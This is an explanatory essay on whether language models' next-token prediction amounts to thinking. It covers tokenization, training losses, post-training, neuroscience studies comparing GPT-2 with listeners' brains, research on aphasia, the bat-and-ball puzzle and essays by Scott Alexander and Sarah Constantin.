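# Whether next-token prediction is a form of thinking, and what checking and looking things up add to it

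## What next-token prediction is, and what "thinking" could mean

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly calculating what could come next. They read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means giving each possible next token a probability, given the text so far. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to papers from 1948 and 1951 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Many people who learn how these models work conclude that they do not think. Whether that follows depends on what "it just predicts the next token" describes and on what thinking is.

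### How a model produces text

Before a model can process a text, a separate program splits it into tokens. The usual method starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often into a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) shows this on the string *abcababc*. The most common pair is *ab*, and replacing it with *d* gives *dcddc*. The most common pair is then *dc*, and replacing it with *e* gives *ede*, which has three symbols instead of eight. On a large body of real text, the method gives common words their own tokens and splits rare ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000 (Pietsch, 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*). *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) attributes a well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry" to tokenization,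 because a model that receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct access to its letters.

The model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. The input is the context, which is all the text the model is given, including what it has just written. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Another small program then chooses one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The weights do not change between runs.

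Here is the loop at work on one short sentence, with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Candidates for the next token | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the | "mat" 0.50, "floor" 0.20, "sofa" 0.10, "roof" 0.05, all others 0.15 | "mat" |
| The cat sat on the mat | full stop 0.70, "and" 0.15, comma 0.05, all others 0.10 | full stop |
| The cat sat on the mat. | a marker that ends the text 0.60, "It" 0.15, "The" 0.10, all others 0.15 | the end marker |

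A program that always picks the most likely token will write "mat" every time. One that picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will write "roof" about one time in twenty, which changes the probabilities for the next token. According to Pietsch, the most interesting and human-like writing comes from sometimes picking a less likely token.

### What pre-training minimises

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict existing text. Boris the Brave's blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* describes how software cuts a text into pairs, each made of an opening and the token that follows it, such as "The" and "cat", then "The cat" and "sat". Nobody has to label anything, because the correct answer is already in the text. Meta pre-trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

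For each pair the software computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.50 after "The cat sat on the" and the training text continues with "mat", the loss is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the text continues with "roof", which the model gave a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.00. The loss would be 0 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1. The software then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The sum of these losses over every token of every training text is the cross-entropy loss, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives as the standard objective.

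Predicting one token at a time might look like a narrower task than modelling whole texts. The chain rule of probability connects the two. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

In the table, the probability of continuing the opening words with "mat", a full stop and the end marker is 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.21. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the three losses (0.69, 0.36 and 0.51) add up to 1.56, which is minus the logarithm of 0.21. Lowering the loss token by token therefore makes whole texts more probable. Baptista and colleagues show that a flexible enough model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the probabilities with which the source text continues after openings of any length. Real models fall short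 of this ideal, and small errors at each step can build up until a long text stops making sense. Even an ideal model would reproduce the false things people write along with the true ones.

Still, predicting the next token accurately can be demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. It argues that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue the page accurately. Boris the Brave is a little more careful about a similar case, saying that continuing "Nine plus nine makes" correctly requires knowing the arithmetic "or at least memorising" it. The loss is the same either way, so a low loss on a familiar sum doesn't show whether the model calculated the answer or memorised it.

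### What post-training changes

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text in the same manner. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers got answers out of base models by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. One such input contained fourteen earlier conversations as examples.

Developers now add post-training, which adjusts the weights further. Part of it applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen texts, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes a complete response, a scoring procedure gives that response a reward, and the software adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded responses become more probable. The score may come from a second model that imitates human ratings, or from a check of the final answer against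 a known solution. Baptista and colleagues give a common version of the objective for training on human preferences. Written as a quantity to maximise, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(\text{text})] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

Here *r* is the reward, averaged over texts that the model produces. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. β sets how much that distance counts.

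A model asked for 347 × 28 might end on 9,716, the correct product, in 30% of its attempts and on 9,616 in 20%. Pre-training on a web page that gives 9,616 would make that wrong answer more probable, because pre-training teaches the model to predict the page's text. Training with a reward of 1 for the correct product and 0 for anything else would make 9,716 more probable, along with the intermediate steps in the successful attempts. Those steps don't have to come from existing text. Developers use rewards of this kind to make reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (intermediate steps in words or symbols) before they answer.

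After such training the model still emits one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how human text continues. Boris the Brave concludes that there is now no meaningful sense in which the model predicts any specific token. Marks and colleagues disagree, at least in emphasis. They argue that the model still predicts what a character, the Assistant, would write, and that post-training mainly refines that character. They say they are unsure how complete this account is, but they point out that tools for picking out concepts inside a base model typically still work on its post-trained version. That finding is about what the network represents, while Boris the Brave's claim is about what the training rewards, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The balance probably also varies between models, because a large β keeps a model near its starting point and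 a small one lets the reward move it much further.

### What "it just predicts the next token" describes

"Next-token prediction" can describe the training goal, the form of the output, or the computation inside the model. People switch between these meanings, and a claim that is true under one may be false under another.

"Next-token prediction" describes the goal of pre-training but leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission is central to *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), which argues that a product can gain a new purpose when its maker reworks it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer began to improve it for play. WD-40 remains a water displacer, the paper argues, although many people use it as a lubricant, because the company never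 reworked the basic product for lubrication. Developers do rework language models to answer questions and give advice, so these uses are now part of what the models are for. This is a reasonable argument about purpose, but it gives little information about mechanism. Play-Doh gained a new purpose even though the toy was largely the old cleaner with added colours and moulds.

The phrase "next-token prediction" accurately describes the output of the models that dominate today. (Diffusion models, a rival design, work on a whole block of text at once.) But the form of an output is weak evidence of how a system produces it. People also speak one word at a time. Boris the Brave draws a comparison with a driver, who can make only one turn at a time but may be following a route planned in advance.

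The phrase "next-token prediction" specifies almost nothing about the computation inside a system, which is the part that matters most for whether the system thinks. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the opening "The Earth revolves around the" as an example. One program might store the whole sentence, while another might hold an organised body of facts about the planets. Both could give "sun" a probability of 0.9, and both would then be next-token predictors. Training on the next token also doesn't force a system to be short-sighted. A calculation made at one word feeds into the predictions for many later words, so the losses on those later words shape it too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) takes the apparent implication that such training produces short-sightedness as the starting point for investigating whether models plan.

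Grzankowski and colleagues argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that two explanations of one event need not compete, so a sceptic can't rule out reasoning just by saying that next-token prediction explains everything a model does. Most people accept that a human action can be explained both by nerve cells and by beliefs. Anyone who thinks the lower-level explanation rules out the higher-level one for models has to say why it doesn't do so for people. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations sometimes do compete. For example, a model trained on human descriptions of feelings may produce such descriptions for that reason alone. They see no such conflict for reasoning, since many next-token problems are reasoning problems. Their argument answers an objection to the claim that models reason, but showing that a particular model reasons requires looking at what it does.

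### What "thinking" could mean

In its broadest sense, thinking is any orderly passage between states that represent something. According to *When it Comes to AI*, a short essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, the journalist James Somers uses a similar definition, that thinking is using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. Next-token prediction could meet the broad definition fairly easily if states inside the network represent things. But a pocket calculator also meets it, because it passes in an orderly way between states that stand for numbers, and few people who ask whether ChatGPT thinks would be satisfied by an answer that also applies to calculators.

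A narrower sense of thinking is inference, in which a thinker accepts one thought because another supports it. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A system could produce "mortal" because the premises support it, or by association, because the words appear together in many textbooks. One correct answer to a famous example is therefore not enough to show inference. Engineers use "inference" more broadly, for any running of a trained model, whatever happens inside. Pietsch means more than this when he claims that models predict by inductive inference, from their training texts to a new continuation. If he is right, the step from evidence to prediction has a logical form, but it is still a separate question whether the system accepts a conclusion *because* the evidence supports it.

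The most demanding sense of "thinking" is inquiry, which means keeping track of doubt and looking for evidence that could remove it. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. The step from the Ark to pairs of animals is sound, but someone who was inquiring would also stop at the name Moses, suspect a mistake and check. Newport denies that a language model could do this, because its network is fixed after training, it runs no experiments, and it has no model of its world that it could update. He is right that the weights are fixed, but the context changes with every token, and many products now connect a model to a search engine or to software that runs code. Any answer to whether language models can inquire therefore has to consider the whole system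 as well as the network.

None of these meanings settles whether a system is conscious. Somers says ChatGPT has a kind of understanding but denies that it has an inner life.

The dispute about models also depends on two claims about people. One is that human thought is itself pattern generation, which produces the continuation that past experience makes likely, without separately testing it. On this view, a person who finishes a friend's sentence or answers a familiar question is doing much the same thing as a language model. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that the brain also learns by predicting its next input.

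The other claim is that reliable reasoning needs more than this. People reach dependable answers when they notice they are unsure, check a result, consult a source, test an idea against the facts or admit they do not know. Without such steps, the claim goes, a fluent answer may be correct, but the person or model giving it has not checked it.

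## People listening to a podcast, and whether the brain also works by prediction

In a February 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people and language models are predictors in much the same sense. He was responding to a dispute over an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had explained that developers do more to a model than train it to predict text. Commenters replied that the rest only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Alexander thinks this reply confuses the process that shaped a system with the thinking the system then does. He argues that a person is also a predictor on any level where a language model is one.

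### Alexander's levels

Alexander describes people and language models as the results of similar stacks of processes.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Original designer | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| Way of learning | Predicting the next input from the senses | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | A model of the world, and methods for using it |
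| Low-level mechanism | Activity in nerve cells | Calculations with the network's weights |

Evolution could not write everything a person needs to know into the genome, such as the words of their native language or their mother's face, so it produced brains that learn from experience. AI companies likewise gave their models a learning procedure because writing in every fact by hand was inefficient. Alexander says the most powerful procedure in both cases is prediction. In an account he admits is oversimplified, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Someone who meets a tiger can best predict what they will see and feel next by knowing that tigers often pounce. Learning to predict therefore builds knowledge of the world, which people use to think.

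Evolution or training can shape a system toward a goal that the system doesn't think about. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about the sum, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander argues that next-token prediction likewise shaped language models without being what they think about. He mentions research at Anthropic which found that the calculation behind one simple prediction involved rotating curved shapes in six dimensions.

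He concedes that the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the AI companies and not to next-token prediction. The closer parallel is the brain's own learning, which he calls a "very close (not exact) analogue" of training on the next token. He supports this neuroscience claim mainly with a Wikipedia description of one theory.

### The theory that the brain learns by predicting

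Predictive coding, or predictive processing, is the theory that the brain keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict what the senses will deliver next, and adjusts the model when the prediction is wrong. A listener who hears "what's in a" may expect "name". If the speaker says "box", the listener's brain can use the mismatch, called a prediction error, to make better predictions later. The neuroscientist Richard Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, attributes the theory's popularity partly to people's experience of learning from their mistakes and partly to artificial neural networks, which learn in a similar way. Antonello and Huth (2024) write in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that researchers first worked out the theory for vision and later extended it to language.

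The theory combines several claims that need different evidence. People might be able to guess upcoming words when asked but not do so while listening normally, or they might predict all the time while listening but learn mostly in other ways. Alexander needs the claim about learning, because he compares how people and models learn, but the experiments on language mostly test whether people predict while they listen.

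### Nine patients and a podcast

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known of these experiments. Nine people with epilepsy, who had 1,339 electrodes on or in their brains between them, listened to a 30-minute episode of the podcast *This American Life*. The electrodes recorded electrical activity far more precisely than sensors outside the head can. Nobody asked the patients to predict anything, and afterwards they filled in a questionnaire that checked whether they had followed the story.

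In a separate task, fifty people went through the transcript one word at a time and typed a guess for each of its 5,113 words. They were right 28% of the time on average, while someone who always guessed "the" would have been right 6% of the time. For about 600 words, more than 70% of the guesses were right. Goldstein and colleagues compared these guesses with GPT-2's predictions. In one passage a photographer "threw down some cookies to try to entice the", and both people and GPT-2 favoured "monkeys". The most common human guess matched GPT-2's top prediction for 49.1% of the words. Words that people found easy to predict were usually easy for GPT-2 as well (a correlation of 0.79), but the correlation was much weaker when GPT-2 was given only the last two words.

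To look for traces of a word in the brain before the listener heard it, Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by a list of 50 numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. For each electrode, and for each moment before or after the start of a word, software then fitted a formula that estimates the electrical signal from the word's numbers:

$$\hat{y}_t = w_{t,1}x_1 + w_{t,2}x_2 + \cdots + w_{t,50}x_{50}$$

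The *x*'s are the word's numbers, *t* is the time relative to the start of the word, and the *w*'s are coefficients fitted to the recordings. Goldstein and colleagues tested the formula on words they had not used to fit it and measured the correlation between the estimated and actual signals. A correlation above chance half a second before a word starts means that the signal at that moment is statistically related to the coming word.

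They found such a connection up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. They also examined the words that GPT-2 predicted wrongly. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2 predicted "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". In cases like this, the signals before the word fitted the numbers for the predicted word, and the signals after it fitted the numbers for the word the patient heard. This is consistent with listeners making the same prediction as GPT-2 and then correcting it.

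Brain activity before a word was higher when GPT-2's prediction of that word was more confident. Activity was also higher for unexpected words than for expected ones about 400 milliseconds after the word began. Goldstein and colleagues link the two results by interpreting the later response as the error signal that predictive processing requires.

They also tested how well GPT-2's internal numbers matched the recordings. A simple embedding gives "shot" the same numbers in a sentence about a camera as in one about a bar, while GPT-2's numbers for it depend on the preceding words. Using GPT-2's numbers, they could estimate the recorded activity better than chance at 208 electrodes in the left half of the brain, including 71 where the simple embeddings had failed. When they swapped the numbers between different occurrences of one word, such as "monkey" early and late in the story, the match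 became much worse. So the brain's response to a word depends on its context, as GPT-2's does. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share prediction before a word, surprise after it, and representations that depend on context, but that their internal mechanisms differ.

Later work found more similarities between language models and the brain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, from 2025, relates the order of a model's layers, the stages of its calculation, to the timing of the brain's responses. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports a closer match for bigger models. Neither finding is direct evidence about whether the brain predicts, because a system could represent language as a model does without having learned in the same way.

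### Whether the early signals are predictions

Many studies have reported the brain's response to surprising words, which is one of the older findings in this field. But the response comes after the word, so it may reflect the effort of fitting an odd word into the sentence rather than a failed prediction. This is why the signals before the word have attracted so much attention and the strongest criticism.

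In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbouring words carry information about each other. Suppose a listener's brain represents only the word it is hearing now, such as "Sherlock". The next word is usually "Holmes", so the fitted formula can use the numbers for "Holmes" to estimate the brain signal for "Sherlock". The correlation would then rise before "Holmes" is heard, even though the listener had not anticipated it.

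To test this, Schönmann and colleagues ran the same analysis with measurements of the recorded sound, such as its loudness and its energy at different pitches, in place of the brain signals. The numbers for a word gave above-chance estimates of the sound before that word, and the estimates were better for predictable words. They found both results in the podcast that Goldstein's patients had heard and in other stories. A sound recording cannot predict, so these two results are not enough to show that a brain does.

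They also found both results in brain recordings from three people who had listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes inside a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In a second set of MEG recordings, from 27 people who had listened to less natural, computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words did not reliably appear in the brain signals. It was also missing from the sound, as one would expect if the advantage in the brain signals came from the sound.

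Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They removed pairs of words that occurred more than once, and in a separate check they removed information about the previous word from each word's numbers. The early signals remained in both cases. When Schönmann and colleagues applied similar corrections to the sound recordings, the apparent predictions also remained. They argue that such corrections change the numbers for the words but leave the regularities of language in whatever the formula is used to estimate.

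The same doubt may apply to the result for wrongly predicted words, which Schönmann and colleagues did not test, although that result looks harder to explain away. GPT-2 predicts "ocean" from the words before it, so the numbers for "ocean" are bound to be related to those words, and a brain still processing them could produce a match.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reanalysed the podcast and Sherlock Holmes recordings to test whether the brain of a listener who expects "monkeys" produces in advance the same pattern of activity that hearing the word produces. They fitted the formula to signals recorded about 300 milliseconds after a word began and tried it on signals from before the word. It worked only for a short stretch just before the word, and that overlap disappeared once they removed the part of the early signal that could be predicted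 from the later one. The early signals themselves remained. Adding the numbers for the next word to the formula improved its estimates only once listeners would have heard that word, whereas adding the numbers for previous words helped straight away. Listeners' brain activity seems to reflect past words more clearly than future ones.

This is evidence against one kind of prediction, in which the brain activates a particular word before the listener hears it. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because the brain could represent an expected word differently from a heard one. Azizpour and colleagues themselves note that the pattern for a word keeps changing after the listener hears it, so there is no stable pattern for an early activation to match. The two critical papers are not fully independent, since they share an author, Jakub Szewczyk, and much of the same data.

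The brain may also predict on a larger scale. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to stories and found that a language model matched the scans better when it was given information about words further ahead. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows slow changes in blood flow. Azizpour and colleagues did not find the effect in their faster recordings. They suggest that fMRI, which in this case averaged over about eight words at a time, may pick up expectations about the general meaning of what is coming. If so, listeners do predict, but their predictions are less like next-token prediction than Alexander's comparison implies.

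None of these critics denies that the brain predicts. Schönmann and colleagues cite many studies in which readers and listeners react to small differences in how predictable a word is. They would count it as evidence for early prediction if brain signals matched an upcoming word more strongly than the regularities of the story alone can explain. They did not find this with MEG, but they think less noisy recordings, such as those from electrodes on the brain, might show it.

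### A match without a shared goal

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models that predict text better also match brain recordings better, and they took this as evidence that prediction is fundamental to how people process language. Antonello and Huth repeated the comparison with fMRI recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. Across 97 sets of internal numbers from different language programs, they found the same strong relationship, with a correlation of 0.847.

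They then scored each set of numbers on how well it could be converted into the internal numbers of a program that translates English into German. This score was also strongly related to the match with the brain, even though English speakers presumably don't understand a podcast by translating it into German. Antonello and Huth propose that some sets of numbers capture more of the general features of language, such as parts of speech, topics, and which person a pronoun refers to. These features help with predicting, translating and understanding, so they improve all the scores.

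Comparing layers within the same model supports this. Antonello and Huth found that the middle layers of language models matched the brain better than the later layers did almost everywhere in the areas that respond to language. The later layers are the best at predicting the next word, because they produce the output, so they should have matched best if the brain matched models because it predicts words.

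More recent evidence suggests that the relevant features may be fairly simple. *Open reviews* (2026) discusses work by Singh, Antonello and colleagues, who used AI to answer 35 plain-language questions at each point in a story. The answers predicted listeners' fMRI signals about as well as a language model's much longer lists of numbers did.

This objection weakens the evidence that brains and models share a goal, but both still seem to pick out many of the same features of language. That is a similarity in what they have learned, which Alexander places one level below how they learn. The similarity is limited, since the features of a podcast's language are a small part of what a person knows about the world.

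### Predicting while acting

Listening to a podcast also suits the comparison unusually well, because the story continues in the same way whatever the listener expects, just as a training text does for a model in pre-training. In most of life, people's actions affect their next input. A child can push a cup towards the edge of a table, then push it again to see whether the result is the same. The child's prediction errors therefore carry information about cause and effect that is harder to get from a record of what other people did. Alexander's own example also involves action, because someone who sees a tiger about to pounce will want to use the prediction to get out of the way. He acknowledges in his essay that he has yet to answer the argument based on the differences between tokens and sense-data.

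One reader who commented on the essay in Astral Codex Ten argued that when people speak, they do more than predict words, because they also have motives for producing them and evaluate what they are about to say.

The contrast between predicting and acting is a good objection to equating a child's learning with pre-training, in which the model's predictions have no effect on the text. It is a weaker objection to comparing people with the finished systems. Reinforcement learning is closer to acting because it rewards the model's own responses, and so is running a program and reading the output.

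### Language and thought in the brain

All the podcast experiments concern how people process language. There is good evidence that people reason with different parts of the brain from those that process language, so we would probably learn little about reasoning even from a perfect match between a model and a listener's brain.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review two decades of research on the language network, a set of connected areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, that become active when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences. If people reasoned in language, these areas should be active during reasoning, and people who lost the use of them should lose the ability to reason.

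Some people lose most of their language after brain damage, a condition called aphasia. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people with severe aphasia who can no longer form or understand sentences properly but can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically, work out causes, plan, and understand what somebody else believes. One man they cite could do algebra. Not everyone with aphasia keeps all these abilities, because the damage often reaches neighbouring areas. But if language were necessary for this kind of reasoning, nobody with such severe aphasia could do it.

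Scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, follow a formal argument, hold things in memory, or read computer code, and other networks are active instead. There are exceptions. For example, people's language areas respond when they judge pictures of events, though less than when they read sentences about the same events. People with damage to those areas can still make these judgements, which suggests that the brain uses language for this task but doesn't need it.

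Language can also work well when reasoning is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability but leaves speech almost typical. They also cite people who struggle to solve problems after brain damage but whose language seems intact. They conclude that a working language system does not by itself give a person the ability to think.

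Most of this evidence comes from adults, and it doesn't show that language is unimportant for learning to think. Deaf children who grow up without access to a sign language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Fedorenko and colleagues also accept that words can make some tasks easier, and that someone may yet find a kind of thinking that requires language. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull rejects their conclusion and argues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. His arguments from aesthetics and a theory of grammar might support a different view of what language is, but they don't explain how a man with severe aphasia does algebra.

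Studies of aphasia show where in the brain people reason, but they can't settle whether a system trained on language can think. A language model is not a copy of the brain's language network. Its training text contains worked sums, proofs, computer programs and arguments, which people produced with their whole brains. A model that learns to continue such text might acquire methods that human brains keep outside the language network, or it might learn only what such text usually looks like.

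Fluency is a poor test of reasoning. Fluent speakers can usually reason too, so people tend to take fluency as a sign of reasoning. But if a person can have one without the other, a model's fluent explanation of a proof isn't much evidence that it can follow the proof.

### How much of Alexander's argument survives

If predictive processing is only partly right, people anticipate much of what they hear and learn partly from their errors, but they also learn from rewards, by imitation and by trying things out. Alexander's objection to the phrase "just a next-token predictor" would still hold in that case. It would hold even if the theory were false, because it needs only a clear case in which the goal that shaped a system is missing from the system's thoughts. Evolution provides one, since it selected people for reproduction, yet a person can do a sum without thinking about reproduction.

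The symmetry between people and models would be weaker, because prediction would be one of several ways people learn, while it is the whole of a model's pre-training. Alexander's levels also leave out how output is produced, and at that level a model may well be a next-token predictor while a person is not. A model writes by choosing one token at a time according to its probability. The fifty people who read the podcast transcript could guess the next word when asked, but that doesn't show that people choose their own words this way.

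Alexander also says that the thinking this training produces looks "good" and "normal" in people and models alike. Whether predictive processing is right doesn't settle that claim. Two systems can learn by the same method and end up with different abilities, especially when one learns from a life and the other from text, and they can also arrive at the same method of adding numbers by different routes. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten took the essay to claim only that being a next-token predictor is irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent. The evidence from neuroscience is consistent with that more modest claim, but leaves open whether any particular model thinks.

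## The bat and the ball, and people who answer without checking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, and many give that answer without checking it. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20.

People who answer "10 cents" seem to give the answer that comes most easily without testing it, which is some evidence that human thought is pattern generation. Their mistake also supports the rival claim that reliable reasoning needs a check, since a single addition would have exposed it.

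### Why 10 cents comes to mind

If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, and

$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad \text{so} \quad 2b = 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad b = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. People who say 10 cents have probably subtracted $1.00 from $1.10. That would be right if the bat cost $1.00, but it costs $1.00 *more than the ball*. Subtracting the difference in price from the total always gives twice the price of the ball.

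The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that people answer 10 cents because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is a believable price for a ball. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* discusses this explanation. The numbers do seem to matter. Frederick notes in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) that people do much better when a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no answer comes readily to mind, so people have to calculate.

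Frederick also found signs that people who solved the puzzle had often thought of the wrong answer first. Some had written 10 cents and crossed it out next to 5 cents, but nobody had done the reverse. When he asked people how many others would get it right, those who answered 10 cents guessed 92%, and those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Presumably only those who answered correctly had noticed that the puzzle was easy to get wrong.

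### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. The last column of the table gives average results from a later analysis of 118 studies, as reported in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*.

| Puzzle | Tempting answer | Correct answer | People who get it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bat and the ball | 10 cents | 5 cents | 32% |
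| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 40% |
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long did it take to cover half the lake? | 24 days | 47 days | 48% |

Between 2003 and 2005 Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, in 35 studies. The average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third of the participants got nothing right, and 17% solved all three puzzles. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18 and students at the University of Toledo 0.57, but even at MIT about half missed at least one. These people could all add $1.10 and 10 cents, so most of the errors can't come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

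The test isn't a pure measure of whether people check their answers, because setting up an equation is easier for someone who is used to doing it. Psychologists have therefore written versions without numbers. Ball and Richardson (2025) give an example in *Metareasoning*. You have one match and enter a dark room with an oil lamp, a newspaper and some wood. What do you light first? Many people say the lamp, but you would have to light the match first.

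### Fast and deliberate thinking

Many psychologists explain these mistakes with a two-process account of thinking. Fast thinking (System 1 or Type 1) is automatic and takes little effort. Frederick's example is recognising your maths teacher when she walks into the room. Deliberate thinking (System 2 or Type 2) is slower and requires holding things in memory and following rules. Finding the square root of 19,163 takes deliberate thinking, because no answer comes to mind straight away. In the usual version of this account, fast thinking produces the answer of 10 cents, and deliberate thinking may then correct it.

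In a later paper, *The Smart System 1*, however, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many people who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle were right from the start. Across seven studies, they asked people to answer twice. People gave the first answer under time pressure while a second task took up part of their attention, which left little room for deliberate thinking. They then had time to reconsider. Many of those whose final answer was right had already given it the first time, and Bago and De Neys conclude that these people used the extra time to verify a correct intuition rather than to correct a mistake.

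Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found a similar pattern in *The smart intuitor*. Cognitive ability correlated more strongly with being right straight away (0.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (0.22). People who reason well may have better intuitions, perhaps because they have practised the relevant steps until they became automatic.

Researchers still dispute how often this happens. Andrew Meyer and Frederick, whose 2023 follow-up covered 59 studies and more than 72,000 people, doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that when people thought aloud in his research, the share of correct answers that came without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the puzzle, with the bat and ball near the top. On the puzzles without numbers, most correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong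 answers did not. The two-process account seems roughly right for many people and many puzzles, but it doesn't describe everyone who gets the answer right.

If a person can reach the right answer by fast thinking, a quick correct answer from a language model isn't evidence that the model did something unlike human thought.

### Constantin's essay about GPT-2

Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, drew a broader comparison between fast thinking and language models. She noticed that the GPT-2 samples OpenAI had just published looked normal when she skimmed them. An article about unicorns read like a real press release, and a fantasy scene like part of a real novel.

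When Constantin concentrated, she noticed that the same texts didn't make sense. The unicorn article described a single distinctive horn and then said the animals had four. In the fantasy scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Another sample described scientists rebuilding President Kennedy's brain from tissue taken from his upper chest. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. She caught the absurdities in a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, but noticed nothing wrong with one on video games, which didn't. She concluded that GPT-2 could already pass as human to people "on autopilot".

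Constantin also thinks that people produce much of their speech and writing on autopilot, and she relies on the economist Robin Hanson here. After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together. Most students get an exam question wrong if its answer differs from what those associations suggest. He calls talking by such associations "babbling" and finds it in small talk, inspirational lectures and the remarks of pundits on subjects they don't understand. Constantin adds that the job applicants she had interviewed all seemed bright in conversation, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem.

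Constantin has better evidence for her claim about reading than for her claim about talking. Anyone can repeat her experience of skimming over a contradiction, but a reader who misses an absurdity may be correcting it without noticing, as people do with typos. If people on autopilot talked as GPT-2 wrote, their talk should contain contradictions like its four-horned unicorns. One commenter on the essay thought GPT-2 seemed more incoherent than almost anything people publish, so asked her for examples of human blog posts that read this way. Others said they could easily tell from casual conversation how intelligent someone was, and Constantin accepted that she had probably assumed her own experience was more universal than it is.

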